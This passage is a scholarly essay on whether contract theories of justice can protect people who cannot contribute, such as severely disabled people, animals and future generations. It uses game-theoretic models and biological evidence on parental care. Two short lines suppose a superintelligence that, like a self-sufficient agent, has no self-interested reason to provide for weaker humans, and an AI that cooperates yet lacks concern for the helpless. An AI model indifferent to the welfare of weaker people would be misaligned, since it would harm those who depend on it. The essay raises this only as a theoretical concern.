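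Stark says that if the minimum turned out too low for adequate care, theorists could go back and revise the difference principle, as Rawls advised them to do with any provisional answer. But they can judge the minimum too low only if they already believe that C should have adequate care. Lim, in *An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice*, credits Stark with respecting Rawls's reasons for his assumption, which few others do, but considers the result incomplete. Beaudry objects that her theory allows a principle of need but gives no reason for it.

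Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls's collected papers, defended him without changing the original position. In a 2006 review of *Frontiers of Justice*, he argued that Nussbaum had read Rawls as too much like Hobbes. Rawls's citizens want fair terms with one another as equals, and don't measure their gains against what each could get alone. Rawls's principles cover only how the major institutions of a cooperating society share out benefits and burdens, and people have other duties to those who can't take part.

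Freeman is right that Rawls's A does not threaten to walk away with his 4 units. But Stark, in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, points to a remaining tension. Rawls grounds people's claims to justice in their being persons, in Kant's sense, yet he also accepts Hume's idea that justice applies only among those of roughly equal ability. And on Freeman's defence, C depends on a duty that Rawls never spelled out. C is then in roughly the same position as Hume's weak creatures, who have a claim on people's humanity but not on their justice.

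### Widening what counts as a contribution

Other philosophers have argued that C contributes more than he seems to. Lawrence Becker held that a return must be fitting and proportionate, which doesn't always mean equal in value, so a person who gives back little may still have done their part. Hartley argued that people with severe intellectual disabilities contribute by engaging with others in relationships. What counts as a contribution also depends partly on convention. Stark observes that some legal systems might treat an unconscious person as contributing through the acts of a trustee.

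Beaudry considers several such contributions. Severely disabled people create jobs for carers, give hospitals a reason to develop treatments that others will later need, and remind everyone else how fragile human life is. He objects that selfish contractors would care only about the jobs, treatments and insights. If they could get these more cheaply from another industry, they would have no further use for disabled people. Someone who insists that caring is a better source of jobs than making yoga mats already assumes that the people receiving care matter.

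He makes a similar point against Silvers and Francis, who based the contract on trust. The trust that trade depends on may be no more than confidence in a prediction, like trusting that somebody will steal a purse left on a busy station platform. A disabled woman, by contrast, trusts that her carer wants what is good for her. Traders could have plenty of the first kind of trust in a society with little of the second.

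As Beaudry says, these arguments work better for people with milder disabilities, who are the majority. He estimates that 2 to 3 per cent of people have an intellectual disability and that about 5 per cent of those have a severe or profound one, or 1 to 1.5 people in every thousand. A contract theorist could treat so small a group as an exception, but being treated as an exception is what a person has to fear when a society decides whether she contributes enough to have rights.

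### Trustees for animals

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism has no veil of ignorance, so people know their own circumstances. He proposed that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. People are moved by the wish to be able to justify their conduct to others. The theory seems to leave out anyone who cannot assess a justification.

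According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon offered two ways of dealing with animals. One is to accept the limited scope of his theory and say that cruelty to animals is wrong for some other reason. The other is to let trustees accept or reject principles on the animals' behalf. A trustee for hens could object to a principle that lets farmers keep them in tiny cages, because the hens suffer greatly and the farmer could house them differently at modest cost. Utilitarians reply that this explanation is roundabout, since the hens' suffering is enough to make the cages wrong.

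Peter Carruthers rejects the idea of trustees for animals in his lecture notes for the University of Maryland, *Contractualism on animals (1)*. He argues that trustees would settle for nothing less than equal rights with humans, far more than common sense allows. He also sees no reason to deny trees trustees, since things can go well or badly for a tree. He thinks the proposal is circular, because a contract is supposed to produce moral rules, but anyone who appoints a trustee for hens must already believe that hens have moral standing.

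The objection about equal rights seems weak, because Scanlon compares how strong people's objections are, and a hen has a strong objection to pain but none to lacking a vote. The charge of circularity holds. A defender can exclude trees because they feel nothing and so give a trustee nothing to report, but this makes feeling the qualification for having a trustee, and that qualification doesn't come from an agreement among rational agents. The charge applies equally to Stark's trustees for people who cannot understand reasons.

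Carruthers does not think that the parties should choose without knowing their species. He argues that sex is morally irrelevant because women would have reason to reject rules that favour men. Rational agents have no such reason to reject rules that exclude animals, because those rules exclude none of them. Some people love animals, but others don't, and Scanlon lets people object to a principle only on their own behalf. An animal lover could therefore complain only of her own distress at hens being caged, which is a much weaker complaint than the hens' own.

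The same argument threatens to exclude babies and people with severe dementia, whom Carruthers wants to include. Rawls at one point had the parties choose on behalf of family lines. Since every human being descends from rational agents, this might protect them all. Carruthers answers that not everyone has children or cares about their parents. A party behind the veil could gamble on being such a person, and in Scanlon's version such a person might reasonably reject rules that give rights to the very young or the very old. The parties also can't simply secure protection for their own old age and extend it to others, because many people don't want the same protections for themselves if they become senile.

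He relies instead on two facts about human psychology. First, most people care about their infants and aged relatives as much as they care about anything, so they could not live with rules that treated them like property. If a Mercedes blocks a mine shaft and someone trapped below would otherwise wait five days, rescuers may wreck the car and compensate its owner, but nobody would accept the same deal if his mother were blocking the shaft. Second, people naturally sympathise with anything in human form. A person who learned to suppress this feeling whenever a baby was inconvenient might become able to suppress it towards anyone, whereas a butcher can slaughter animals and still be a good father.

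Both arguments could persuade selfish contractors, but only to the extent that their psychological claims are correct. Some people love their dogs as deeply as their relatives, and the argument from attachment ought to cover those dogs too. Carruthers also acknowledges that many communities have permitted infanticide and the killing of the old and remained stable. He attributes their stability to traditional beliefs that modern people no longer share, and adds that these communities often lived close to starvation.

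### People who do not yet exist

Rawls tried to include future generations through his just savings principle, which governs how much each generation must pass on in capital, knowledge and good institutions. But the parties in the original position all belong to one generation, though they don't know which, and nothing they decide can change whether earlier generations saved. Selfish parties would therefore save nothing.

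At first Rawls dealt with this by assuming that the parties care about their descendants, which is where the family lines came from. Later he had them choose the rate of saving they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Suppose the rule requires each generation to give up 1 unit and brings it 1.5 from the one before. The parties will want the rule, since they can't have the 1.5 without agreeing to give up the 1. But they face that choice only because Rawls assumes that everyone obeys the principles, and it is a further question whether saving could be an equilibrium among real generations, the first of which gives up 1 unit and receives nothing.

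*What We Owe to Future People* (Finneron-Burns 2015) concludes that no plausible membership of the original position can deal with future people. If the parties are only people now living, they have no selfish reason to save for later generations. If they include everyone who will ever live, the membership depends on what they decide, because saving and spending affect who is born. If they include everyone who might ever live, most of them represent people who will never exist.

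Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, identifies two obstacles, one of which he calls the mutuality problem. Generations that never overlap have no benefits and burdens of cooperation to share. He tries to solve this with a theory of indirect reciprocity between generations. He points out that later people have some power over earlier ones, since they can honour or blacken the reputations of the dead and continue or abandon their projects. Finneron-Burns replies that even if such acts harm the dead, future people still cannot affect the quality of anyone's life now. Her reply seems right about selfish reasons. A man building a cathedral has a stake in what his successors do, but many people have no such project.

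Scanlon's theory avoids the mutuality problem because justifying oneself to someone does not require trading with them. Anyone who builds a power plant that will leak radiation in two centuries can ask whether the people living near it then could reasonably object.

The other obstacle is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose Mary can have a child in summer or in winter. Because of a rare condition, a winter child will have serious ailments but a life still worth living. She chooses winter because being heavily pregnant in hot weather is mildly inconvenient. Her choice seems wrong, but nobody has grounds to complain of it. The winter child would otherwise not have existed, since a different egg and sperm would have joined, and the summer child never exists. Large policies also change who will exist, because they alter which people meet and when they conceive.

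Cormack answers that we can wrong people without harming them, by violating rights they will have. Parfit proposed letting living people object on impartial grounds, for the sake of whoever will exist. The *Contractualism* entry warns that this may abandon the spirit of the theory, which was supposed to rest on what each individual could say on their own behalf. The non-identity problem is independent of the reciprocity problem, so a theory could solve one without solving the other.

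### Why dependents have a claim

Kittay compares contract theorists to lost hikers in New England who ask an old man the way and are told that he "wouldn't start from here". Nussbaum does not start from a contract, and her approach covers C immediately. But B, who has to help pay for C's nurse, may ask why he should. Gauthier could at least tell B that he gains by keeping his word to A. Rawls could tell him that he would have agreed to the rules if he hadn't known who he was. Nussbaum answers that C has a claim in justice, based on "the dignity of our human need itself".

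This comes close to restating what B doubts. Nussbaum locates human dignity in practical reasoning and sociability, and treats bodily need as part of both. Yet she also wants to include people who can reason very little, and calls Sesha's life tragically out of step with the lives of most members of her species. It is not obvious why the abilities of other humans should determine what people owe to Sesha. Nussbaum also set a limit of her own in *Frontiers of Justice*, where she doubted that the life of someone in a permanent vegetative state is a human life in the relevant sense.

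She hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which people of different religions and philosophies accept the list of capabilities for their own reasons. She does not try to prove that people have this dignity. C cannot join a consensus or sign a contract, so those who can reason still decide for him. This objection concerns only who chooses, and it does him no harm if they include him. But his protection then depends on whether enough people come to agree.

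Her defenders can fairly say that every theory has to start from some premise. Gauthier assumed that only a person's own interests give him reasons, Rawls that citizens are free and equal, and Scanlon that people want to justify themselves to others. Nussbaum's premise is no stranger than these, and more people may believe it than believe Gauthier's. But it is much closer to the conclusion she draws from it, so it does less to persuade anyone who doesn't already care about C.

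Beaudry would keep the contract for dealings between independent adults and explain duties to severely disabled people by relationships of care and trusteeship. He concedes that such a theory needs a way to settle conflicts between the two kinds of duty. He also says that he has not argued for the equal standing of people with severe intellectual disabilities. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan think that moral status depends on a being's own capacities, whatever its species, and that humans with very limited capacities have a lower status. Beaudry leaves his answer to them for another occasion.

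## Game-theoretic models of which dependents a norm can protect

In the bargaining example, A and B have no reason to feed C, who can produce nothing and will never help them in return. But people live among neighbours who remember their behaviour and later decide whether to help them. Even a selfish woman might feed C if she expected others to punish her for refusing.

Economists study this possibility with overlapping-generations models, in which each person is young while the previous generation is old, and old while the next generation is young. Samuelson (1958) introduced the idea in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*. Hammond (1975) asked in *Charity* whether charity is altruism or cooperative egoism, and *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* credits him with applying the model to whether pension schemes can last.

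### Feeding the old

Suppose one young woman and one old woman are alive at any time. The young one harvests 10 units of food, the old one harvests nothing, and food rots before the next harvest. A woman's utility at each stage of life is the square root of what she eats, so the first few units matter more to her than the last few. If she keeps her whole harvest, she gets √10 = 3.16 when young and nothing when old. If every young woman gives 5 units to the old woman, each gets √5 + √5 = 4.47 over her life.

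The two women can't arrange this by trade because the old one will die before she could return the food, so the young woman's reward has to come from someone who hasn't been born yet.

A threat can sustain support for the old when trade can't. Suppose that each generation refuses support to anyone who gave none. The discount factor, δ, is the weight that a young woman gives to her old age compared with the present. Giving is worth √5 + δ√5 to her and refusing is worth √10, so she gives if δ is at least √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

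The threat to withhold food from misers fails if the rule is simply "feed only those who gave". A young woman who meets an old miser then does better to feed her, since withholding would spoil her own record and leave her hungry later. The miser can foresee this, so the threat does not deter her. The threat works if withholding from a miser counts as proper conduct. A young woman who punishes a miser then eats 10 units now and 5 later, for a total utility of 5.40 without discounting, so she prefers to carry out the threat.

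She also has to know how the old woman behaved. A record with a single mark for good or bad standing is enough. The game in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) has the same structure. Each agent interacts once when young and once when old, and a one-bit record links the two interactions. The threat fails if nobody keeps a record or if people can forge it.

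In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved a much more general result, a version of game theory's folk theorem. If people live long enough and overlap for long enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that benefits all of them.

Modern retirement relies on the same mechanism, though money obscures it. Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, points out that a saver holds a financial claim on things that younger people will make, rather than a stock of food. Younger people could cheat her, for instance through hyperinflation, but they mostly don't, and people in rich countries can give up about a fifth of their earnings while working and then live for about 18 years without work. Heath counts this as indirect reciprocity.

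### Adding someone who never works

Now suppose there is always someone like C, who can never work and needs 1 unit of food. The two women share the other 9 units, and each gets √4.5 + √4.5 = 4.24 over her life. The rule about proper conduct now covers C too, so the next generation refuses support to anyone who let him starve.

A young woman who feeds the old woman but not C eats 5.5 units now and nothing later, which is worth 2.35 to her. Feeding neither is worth 3.16. Without discounting, feeding both is worth 4.24, so she feeds both. With discounting, she does so if δ is at least 0.49.

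Self-interest can therefore sustain care for C, a man who will never repay or punish anyone. The women enforce the rule on one another, with a threat they already need for their own pensions.

| Norm | Young woman eats | Old woman eats | C eats | Each woman's lifetime utility | Lowest δ at which it is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone for herself | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | Any |
| Support the old | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 0.41 |
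| Support the old and C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.24 | 0.49 |
| Support the old and burn 1 unit | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 0.49 |

All four norms are equilibria, and burning a unit of food at every harvest is as stable as feeding C. Without discounting, the fear of a hungry old age could make the women give up as much as half of the harvest, whether they fed it to C or burned it. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson stated the general point in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

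In the table, self-interest therefore neither rules out nor favours a norm of caring for C. No woman gains if she alone stops caring for him, but every woman would be better off if they all stopped together.

### Which norm people end up with

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has developed the first conclusion furthest. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argued that a system of rules for mutual advantage need not require everyone to contribute, and could benefit people who never can.

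*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) uses a game in which chance makes each person a provider, an active recipient or an inactive recipient in each round. A provider has a good to divide. An active recipient can reject the provider's offer, which destroys the good, but an inactive recipient can do nothing. Anyone who offers an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. Providers then give the guilty person nothing, and active recipients reject every offer he makes. A provider who cheats an inactive recipient, such as an unconscious man, therefore loses in later rounds when he meets people who are awake. Vanderschraaf noted that some people could be inactive all their lives.

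Eriksson accepts that the equilibrium exists but denies that selfish people would choose it. If contributors can see who will never contribute, they do better by splitting the same goods among fewer people, and they have no reason to set up punishments that force them to share with non-contributors. In the table, this is the choice between 4.24 and 4.47. One could answer that a theory of mutual advantage needs to show only that everyone is better off than with no rules, and the women are. But then the theory permits care for C without giving anyone a reason to prefer it.

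Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, separates three objections that critics tend to conflate: that justice as mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first objection. Van Schoelandt concedes that protection isn't guaranteed and treats its likelihood as a subject for research.

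Theorists have proposed several ways for a society to settle on one of many equilibria. *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (Heath 1997) cites the game theorist Ken Binmore, who interprets the social contract as a device for choosing among them. The device helps C only if the people using it care about him or don't know whether they will be in his place. Women who know they can work would all vote for 4.47.

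Competition between groups is another candidate. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* describes how conformity and punishment keep behaviour uniform within each group, so groups with more useful norms can displace the others. This could explain why pensions spread and bonfires didn't. Group competition doesn't obviously favour feeding C, because a group that feeds him has slightly less food for everyone else.

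Punishment might also benefit the person who punishes. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that theorists concluded too quickly that punishment can stabilise any behaviour and that only competition between groups can explain cooperation. In their simulations, an agent who punishes a shirker benefits from the shirker's labour in later rounds, so both punishment and cooperation evolve. This mechanism works where the punisher shares in what the shirker produces. It would not reward a woman who punishes her neighbour for neglecting the dependent C, because the neighbour then feeds C and the woman gets none of that food.

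The economist Robert Sugden offers a more promising route, which doesn't rely on self-interest alone, in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (2019). He starts from a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workmates took up a collection for a man who was too sick or injured to work. In the model, a worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing, and with it his claim on the next collection, until he contributes again. The practice remains stable if workers also treat people who can never contribute as always in good standing, provided there are few enough of them.

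Sugden denies that this makes the arrangement mutually advantageous. Such practices probably grow out of agreements between pairs of people who can help each other, and nobody would make such an agreement with C. But once the practice exists, he thinks it is a small mental step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". People may also find it inhumane to leave someone out.

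The small amount each worker would have to give up makes Sugden's account more plausible. The table exaggerates this amount because one person in three is like C, while Beaudry's estimate suggests a figure nearer one in a thousand. If there were one such person for every thousand workers, and that person needed the whole harvest of five workers, each worker would give up 0.05 units out of 10. Selfish workers would still vote to keep the 0.05, but they would lose little if outvoted, and a modest amount of sympathy or habit could decide the vote. The argument is much weaker in a village close to starvation.

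### People disabled in mid-life and people disabled from birth

Workers have a selfish reason to insure one another against disability in mid-life. In *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics*, Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado (2025) show that this kind of reason depends on the chance of changing places. In their model, people decide each period how much of their income to share, and with some probability the rich and the poor then swap positions. Sharing is stable only if that probability is above zero and people are patient enough.

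In a simplified version, two neighbours pool their incomes of 9 and 1, so that each eats 5. If either refuses, he keeps his own income and the pooling ends for good.

- If a coin toss decides each year who will be rich, the neighbour who is rich now keeps sharing if δ is at least 0.76.
- If they change places only one year in ten, he keeps sharing if δ is at least 0.94.
- If they never change places, he refuses, however patient he is.

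No healthy adult will ever be in C's position, so in the table his care continues only because the women have tied it to a bargain with each other.

People can also lose their incentive to stay insured after they join. Heath observes that a pension fund uses the unspent savings of members who die early to support those who live long. Everyone gains by joining, but a member who learns that she will die soon would want to withdraw her money. Similarly, a reliable genetic test at age twenty could undermine disability insurance if those who learned they were safe could leave.

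If selfish contributors couldn't tell C apart from someone who will recover, they would have to help either everyone who is incapacitated or nobody, and they would usually prefer to help everyone. Eriksson thinks it is usually easy to tell in practice, at least for the most severe disabilities. She also considers counting obedience to the law as a contribution, since even a very disabled person can refrain from crime. But, as in Hobbes's bargain, restraint is worth little from someone who poses no threat, and a promise not to assault C would not provide him with the food he needs.

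Most disabled people are not in C's position. A man who harvests 3 units and needs 2 leaves more for everyone else, so selfish neighbours would want him in the group. They would also pay for a ramp or training if it raised his output by more than it cost them. Self-interest therefore protects many disabled people, but on terms that Eriksson finds unappealing, because their claim to a ramp lasts only as long as it brings in more than it costs.

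### Animals

The numbers in the table would stay the same if C were a cow too old to give milk. The women could refuse support in old age to anyone who starved the cow, and each would then feed it out of self-interest. The calculation does not depend on C's species or suffering, so a society could protect old cows in this way and let orphans die.

Vanderschraaf saw that his argument might extend to embryos and some nonhuman creatures, and concluded that the real danger for his theory was that it was "too inclusive". The theory certainly allows for norms that protect many kinds of beings, but animals are in a worse position than C when people choose among those norms. Protecting the few people like C takes very little from each worker, while protecting all farm animals would deprive most people of food they like. Extending the norm to animals also takes a larger mental step than the small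 one Sugden described, because a rule that begins "everyone who is not sick" was about workmates.

### Distant generations

In the pension example, food passes from the young to the old. A norm that protects future people has to make the old leave something behind for the young. Young people can enforce this on the generation just before them by supporting their elders only if the elders kept the fields fertile.

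Gauthier hoped that such links would form a chain reaching into the far future. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius 1999) illustrates the idea with a family. Your nephew will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Your daughter knows this, so she won't look after you unless you set the money aside for him. Your nephew can therefore penalise you for overspending, even if you die before he is born.

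Heath (1997) modeled this as a repeated game and concluded that selfish generations would not ruin the resources on which later cooperation depends. Arrhenius gives a simpler version. Four people of different ages share a cornfield, and each lives for four periods of twenty years. If *x* of them work in a period, each worker gets 2*x* and each shirker gets 2*x* + 3. The oldest always shirks, because they won't be alive to be punished, so the other three work and get 6 each while the oldest gets 9. Over a lifetime, each person gets 6 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 27. If anyone younger shirks, everyone stops working for good and gets 3 per period. Someone who shirks in youth therefore gets 7 in that period and 3 in each of the next three, for a total of only 16.

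Now the farmers discover a fertiliser that increases this period's harvest but permanently destroys the soil four periods later. Once the soil is dead, nobody can reward or punish anyone by working or refusing to work. People in the period just before therefore have no reason to work, so neither do the people before them, and so on back to the present. The farmers would lose more than they gain from the fertiliser, so they don't use it. Heath adds that the non-identity problem doesn't arise here, because the farmers are protecting their own income, whoever is born later.

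Arrhenius shows that this protection has large gaps. Suppose the fertiliser kills the soil for only one period, after which it recovers. Someone born just before the bad period gets 22 over her life by working whenever work pays, and 14 by shirking straight away. She therefore keeps working, cooperation survives, and the farmers who used the fertiliser go unpunished. Later farmers could do the same for ever. The first farmers could also leave the field permanently poor, with a harvest only slightly better than everyone would get without cooperating. Their descendants would still work, because they would still gain slightly from cooperating.

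Selfish generations thus pass a benefit on only if each would lose by failing to do so. This gives people a reason not to destroy all future cooperation within a few generations, but hardly any reason to protect people living two hundred years from now from a temporary disaster, or to leave them more than they need to keep the system going. Arrhenius also doubts the backward reasoning from the last period, because it assumes that people are perfectly rational and know this about one another. If real people don't reason like that, even the protection against permanent ruin is weaker than Heath's argument suggests.

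### When nobody can punish the strong

The women feed C because they will grow old and need other people. Suppose one of them has food of her own for her old age, on top of whatever the young give her. If she has more than about 2.7 units, she does better to keep her harvest than to join a scheme that supports both the old and C. She would still join a scheme that supports only the old until she has 5 units. As people become more self-sufficient, they therefore have a selfish reason to stop feeding C before they have one to stop supporting each other.

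A woman with 10 units at every age would have no selfish reason to join either scheme, unless the others could take her food or injure her. If they can't, even a perfect record of her conduct would make no difference to her. She is like the rich neighbour who will never become poor, and patience gives her no reason to join, because she has no worse future to insure against. Although the other women can still work, they are in C's position relative to her, because they have nothing she wants that she can't simply take. She might still feed them out of affection, but none of the threats in these models would give her a reason to. Some models put a superintelligence in the same position among humans.

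If there are several such women and they still need something from one another, such as help against a common enemy, they can punish each other. They could then sustain a norm of feeding everyone weaker than themselves, just as the original women sustained a norm of feeding C. They could equally well sustain a norm of helping only each other, which would leave each of them with more to eat.

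## Parental care as the origin of concern for the helpless: evidence from biology and psychology

In Sugden's account, a little sympathy could determine whether workmates share with someone who will never contribute. Many biologists and psychologists trace that sympathy to parental care. Human infants die without years of care, so natural selection favoured adults who responded strongly to crying, small size and helplessness. Adults who respond to those cues will sometimes respond to them in a stranger's child or a puppy. On this hypothesis, concern for other helpless beings is a by-product of selection for parental care.

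If concern for the helpless originated in parental care, an AI system that learned to cooperate might still lack it, unless its developers built in something like the maternal instincts that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed.

### Hamilton's rule and the carer who cannot tell

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative. Let *c* be what the helper loses, *b* what the recipient gains, both counted in expected offspring, and *r* their relatedness, which is ½ for a parent and child, ¼ for an aunt and niece, and 0 for strangers. A tendency to help spreads if

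*rb* > *c*

*The inclusive fitness controversy* describes a more general version of Hamilton's rule that covers all natural selection, in which relatedness (*r*) need not come from family ties. Because that version is abstract, people disagree about how much it explains. The simple version is enough here.

Suppose that feeding an infant lowers a woman's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the infant's by 3. Weighted by relatedness, the benefit of feeding her own child is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds her loss. The benefit of feeding a niece is ¼ × 3 = 0.75, which is less than her loss, and the benefit of feeding a stranger's child is 0.

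Suppose a mother can't tell infants apart and feeds every one that cries. If a fraction *p* of the infants she meets are her own and the rest are unrelated to her, her average return is 1.5*p* − 1, which is above zero when *p* is more than two thirds. Selection can therefore favour feeding every infant, even though up to a third of the food goes to other people's children.

A mother would do better if she could recognise her own child without error. But suppose a choosy mother turns away every infant that isn't hers and also, by mistake, one in ten of her own.

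| Share of infants met who are her own | Average gain from feeding every infant | Average gain from being choosy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.10 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 98% | 0.47 | 0.44 |

When more than about 95 per cent of the infants a mother meets are her own, she does better to feed them all than to be selective, because avoiding the few strangers isn't worth the risk of starving her own child. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* (Razik, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off between wasting care on other animals' young and ignoring one's own. So we should expect parents to care broadly where they rarely meet strangers' infants, and narrowly where they meet them often.

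### Swallows, sheep and kangaroos

Closely related species of swallow differ in whether parents accept chicks that are not their own. Bank swallows nest in crowded colonies, where fledglings often fly into the wrong burrow. Rough-winged swallows use similar burrows but usually nest apart from their own kind. In *The Evolution of Parent-Offspring Recognition in Swallows*, Beecher (1990) reports that he and his colleagues swapped chicks between nests shortly before the chicks' first flights. Bank swallows accepted all 20 of their own chicks, which the researchers had handled and put back, but only 4 of 18 foster chicks. Rough-winged swallows accepted all 14 of their own and all 12 foster chicks. Barn swallows, which are not adapted to colonies either, kept 58 per cent of their own chicks and 42 per cent of the foster chicks. Beecher treats this as no real difference, since many of the missing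 chicks may have flown off.

Little auks seem to break the pattern because they breed in colonies, yet parents in the experiment described in *Mine or my neighbours' offspring* kept feeding swapped chicks as before. But little auk chicks stay in their burrow until they leave for good, so a parent who remembers the burrow will almost always feed the right chick. The number of strangers' young nearby matters less than *p*, which measures how often a parent encounters one at feeding time.

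Mammals differ in whether mothers care for young that are not their own. *Conserved and differing functions of the endocrine system across different social systems* (Sosnowski and Brosnan, 2024) explains that a mother rat will care for any pup she finds, and other rats' pups rarely turn up in her nest. A ewe gives birth to one or two lambs in a flock, learns their smell around the birth, and drives other lambs away.

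Eastern grey kangaroos live in groups but recognise their young poorly. In *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, King, Forsyth and colleagues (2015) found that unrelated mothers adopted 11 of 326 young over six years. Adoption was likelier in years when more females had large young in the pouch. This doesn't contradict the prediction that crowding leads to better recognition, because crowding causes more mistakes straight away, while selection against those mistakes would sharpen recognition only over many generations. The mistakes also did harm, as four of the adopting mothers lost the young they had been carrying.

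These kangaroos don't seem to have pitied orphans. Twelve young aged 12 to 17 months lost their mothers, and no female adopted any of them. Most females were aggressive towards them. King and colleagues suspect that the adoptions happened during disturbances, when a mother about to flee let the nearest joey climb in. If so, the adoptions were a by-product of parental care and did not come from concern for the helpless.

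### Species that share the work

Human mothers, unlike ewes, have help raising their young. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued that our ancestors' children needed more food than a mother could supply, so grandmothers, older siblings, fathers and sometimes unrelated adults helped to feed and carry them. Selection would then have favored finding babies appealing even in adults who weren't parents, and babies who could attract helpers would have been more likely to survive. Hrdy's account leaves the by-product hypothesis less to explain, because some of the concern for other people's children would have evolved through its benefits to kin or the help it brought in return.

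Comparisons between species give this some support. In one common experiment, an animal can put food within reach of its group-mates but gets none itself. According to *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?*, the best predictor of how much a species gives in such tests is how much animals other than the mother help with infants. The pattern is less clear within species. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, studied 49 common marmosets, small monkeys that share infant care, and found less giving in groups with more female helpers. Primates are also a narrow sample, since shared infant care is more widespread in other kinds of animal (*Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*).

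*Variation in helper effort among cooperatively breeding bird species* reports that, across species, helpers at the nest do more for broods to which they are more closely related.

Razik and colleagues saw a vampire bat care for an unrelated pup in a captive colony they had formed from females from sites up to 340 kilometres apart. Two strangers, BD and Lilith, began to groom each other, and BD came to feed Lilith more often than any other bat did. When Lilith died 19 days after giving birth, BD began feeding the orphan more often and nursed it, although she had shown no sign of being pregnant. None of the 20 other females did anything comparable. This suggests that cooperation between adults can lead one to give parental care to the other's young, even though the young have nothing to offer in return. But it is a single case, and captivity may have encouraged it.

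### Hormones, brain circuits and rescue

Experiments on rodents show that researchers can sometimes start or stop parental care by acting on the brain. Virgin female rats usually avoid pups, but in a 1979 experiment with 35 rats, virgins that received the hormone oxytocin in the brain began to mother pups within hours. A later experiment with 36 rats found no effect, perhaps because the strains differed. The evidence from mothers is firmer, since rats that have just given birth are slower to mother their pups when researchers block the hormone. Young female prairie voles look after pups that aren't theirs, but stop when researchers block their oxytocin receptors.

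In ewes, however, oxytocin helps the mother accept her own lamb and reject others. Sosnowski and Brosnan add that oxytocin can increase aggression towards outsiders, and that a growing number of studies find no effect. The same hormone supports broad care in one species and narrow care in another, so we can infer little from its presence in humans about how far human concern extends.

*Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* outlines the most detailed account of how this system could produce human altruism, developed by the psychologist Stephanie Preston. A circuit that includes the amygdala, the nucleus accumbens and part of the hypothalamus shifts an animal from avoiding newborns to approaching them. Birth usually causes the shift, but repeated contact with pups can also cause it in virgin females and even in males, who may then retrieve and protect unrelated young.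 Preston thinks a similar response moves people to run into burning buildings or icy water for strangers, if they see someone vulnerable in immediate distress and know what to do.

To test Preston's prediction, Vickers, Seidler and colleagues (2023), in *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, had 29 people in a brain scanner and 117 students at computers read descriptions of charities. In each round, participants received a few tokens worth real money and decided how many to give away. They gave 69.2 per cent of their tokens to charities for babies and children and 56.4 per cent to charities for adults. Among those in the scanner, people whose giving best fitted the prediction had more activity in brain areas that prepare movement.

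Charities for babies received more, as expected, but charities for adults still received about four fifths as much, so most of the generosity in this experiment did not depend on the recipients being babies. Differences in brain activity among 29 people are also weak evidence about evolution.

### Round faces and broken legs

The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that a "baby schema" triggers human care: a large head, a domed forehead, big low-set eyes, round cheeks, short limbs and soft skin. Researchers mostly tested this with simple drawings until *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception* (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009), which used altered photographs of 17 infants. One version of each photograph had a rounder face, higher forehead and bigger eyes, and another had the opposite features. Students saw each face for four seconds and rated it from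 1 to 5.

The 62 students who rated cuteness found the rounder faces cuter. The other 44 rated how much they would like to take care of the infant, and they also preferred the rounder faces to the narrower ones. The published statistics imply that this preference was large, averaging about 1.4 times its standard deviation across women and 1.1 times across men. Women also preferred the rounder faces to the unaltered photographs, but men did not.

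Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, then showed the faces to 16 childless women in a scanner. Rounder faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region linked to the expectation of reward. But Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, cite two studies by another group that scanned mothers and found no such difference. Bos, Spencer and Montoya (2018), in *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, found that a dose of oxytocin weakened the brain's response in 23 childless women, although they had expected it to strengthen the response.

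Kawaguchi and Waller also question whether the response is inborn. Children aged three to six look longer at rounder faces, whether human, dog or cat, but babies aged three and six months look longer at adults than at other babies. Nobody has tested whether these facial proportions attract care in any other species.

According to their review, adults sometimes respond less warmly to infants whose faces show signs of low weight, premature birth or a disorder. Natural selection might have favoured this weaker response, since a parent with little food would leave more descendants by feeding the child more likely to survive. In many societies parents have killed newborns they could not raise, so the response to a baby's face is not automatic. If cute faces were all that moved people, the dying children whom Mohamed Bzeek fostered would have received less concern than healthy ones.

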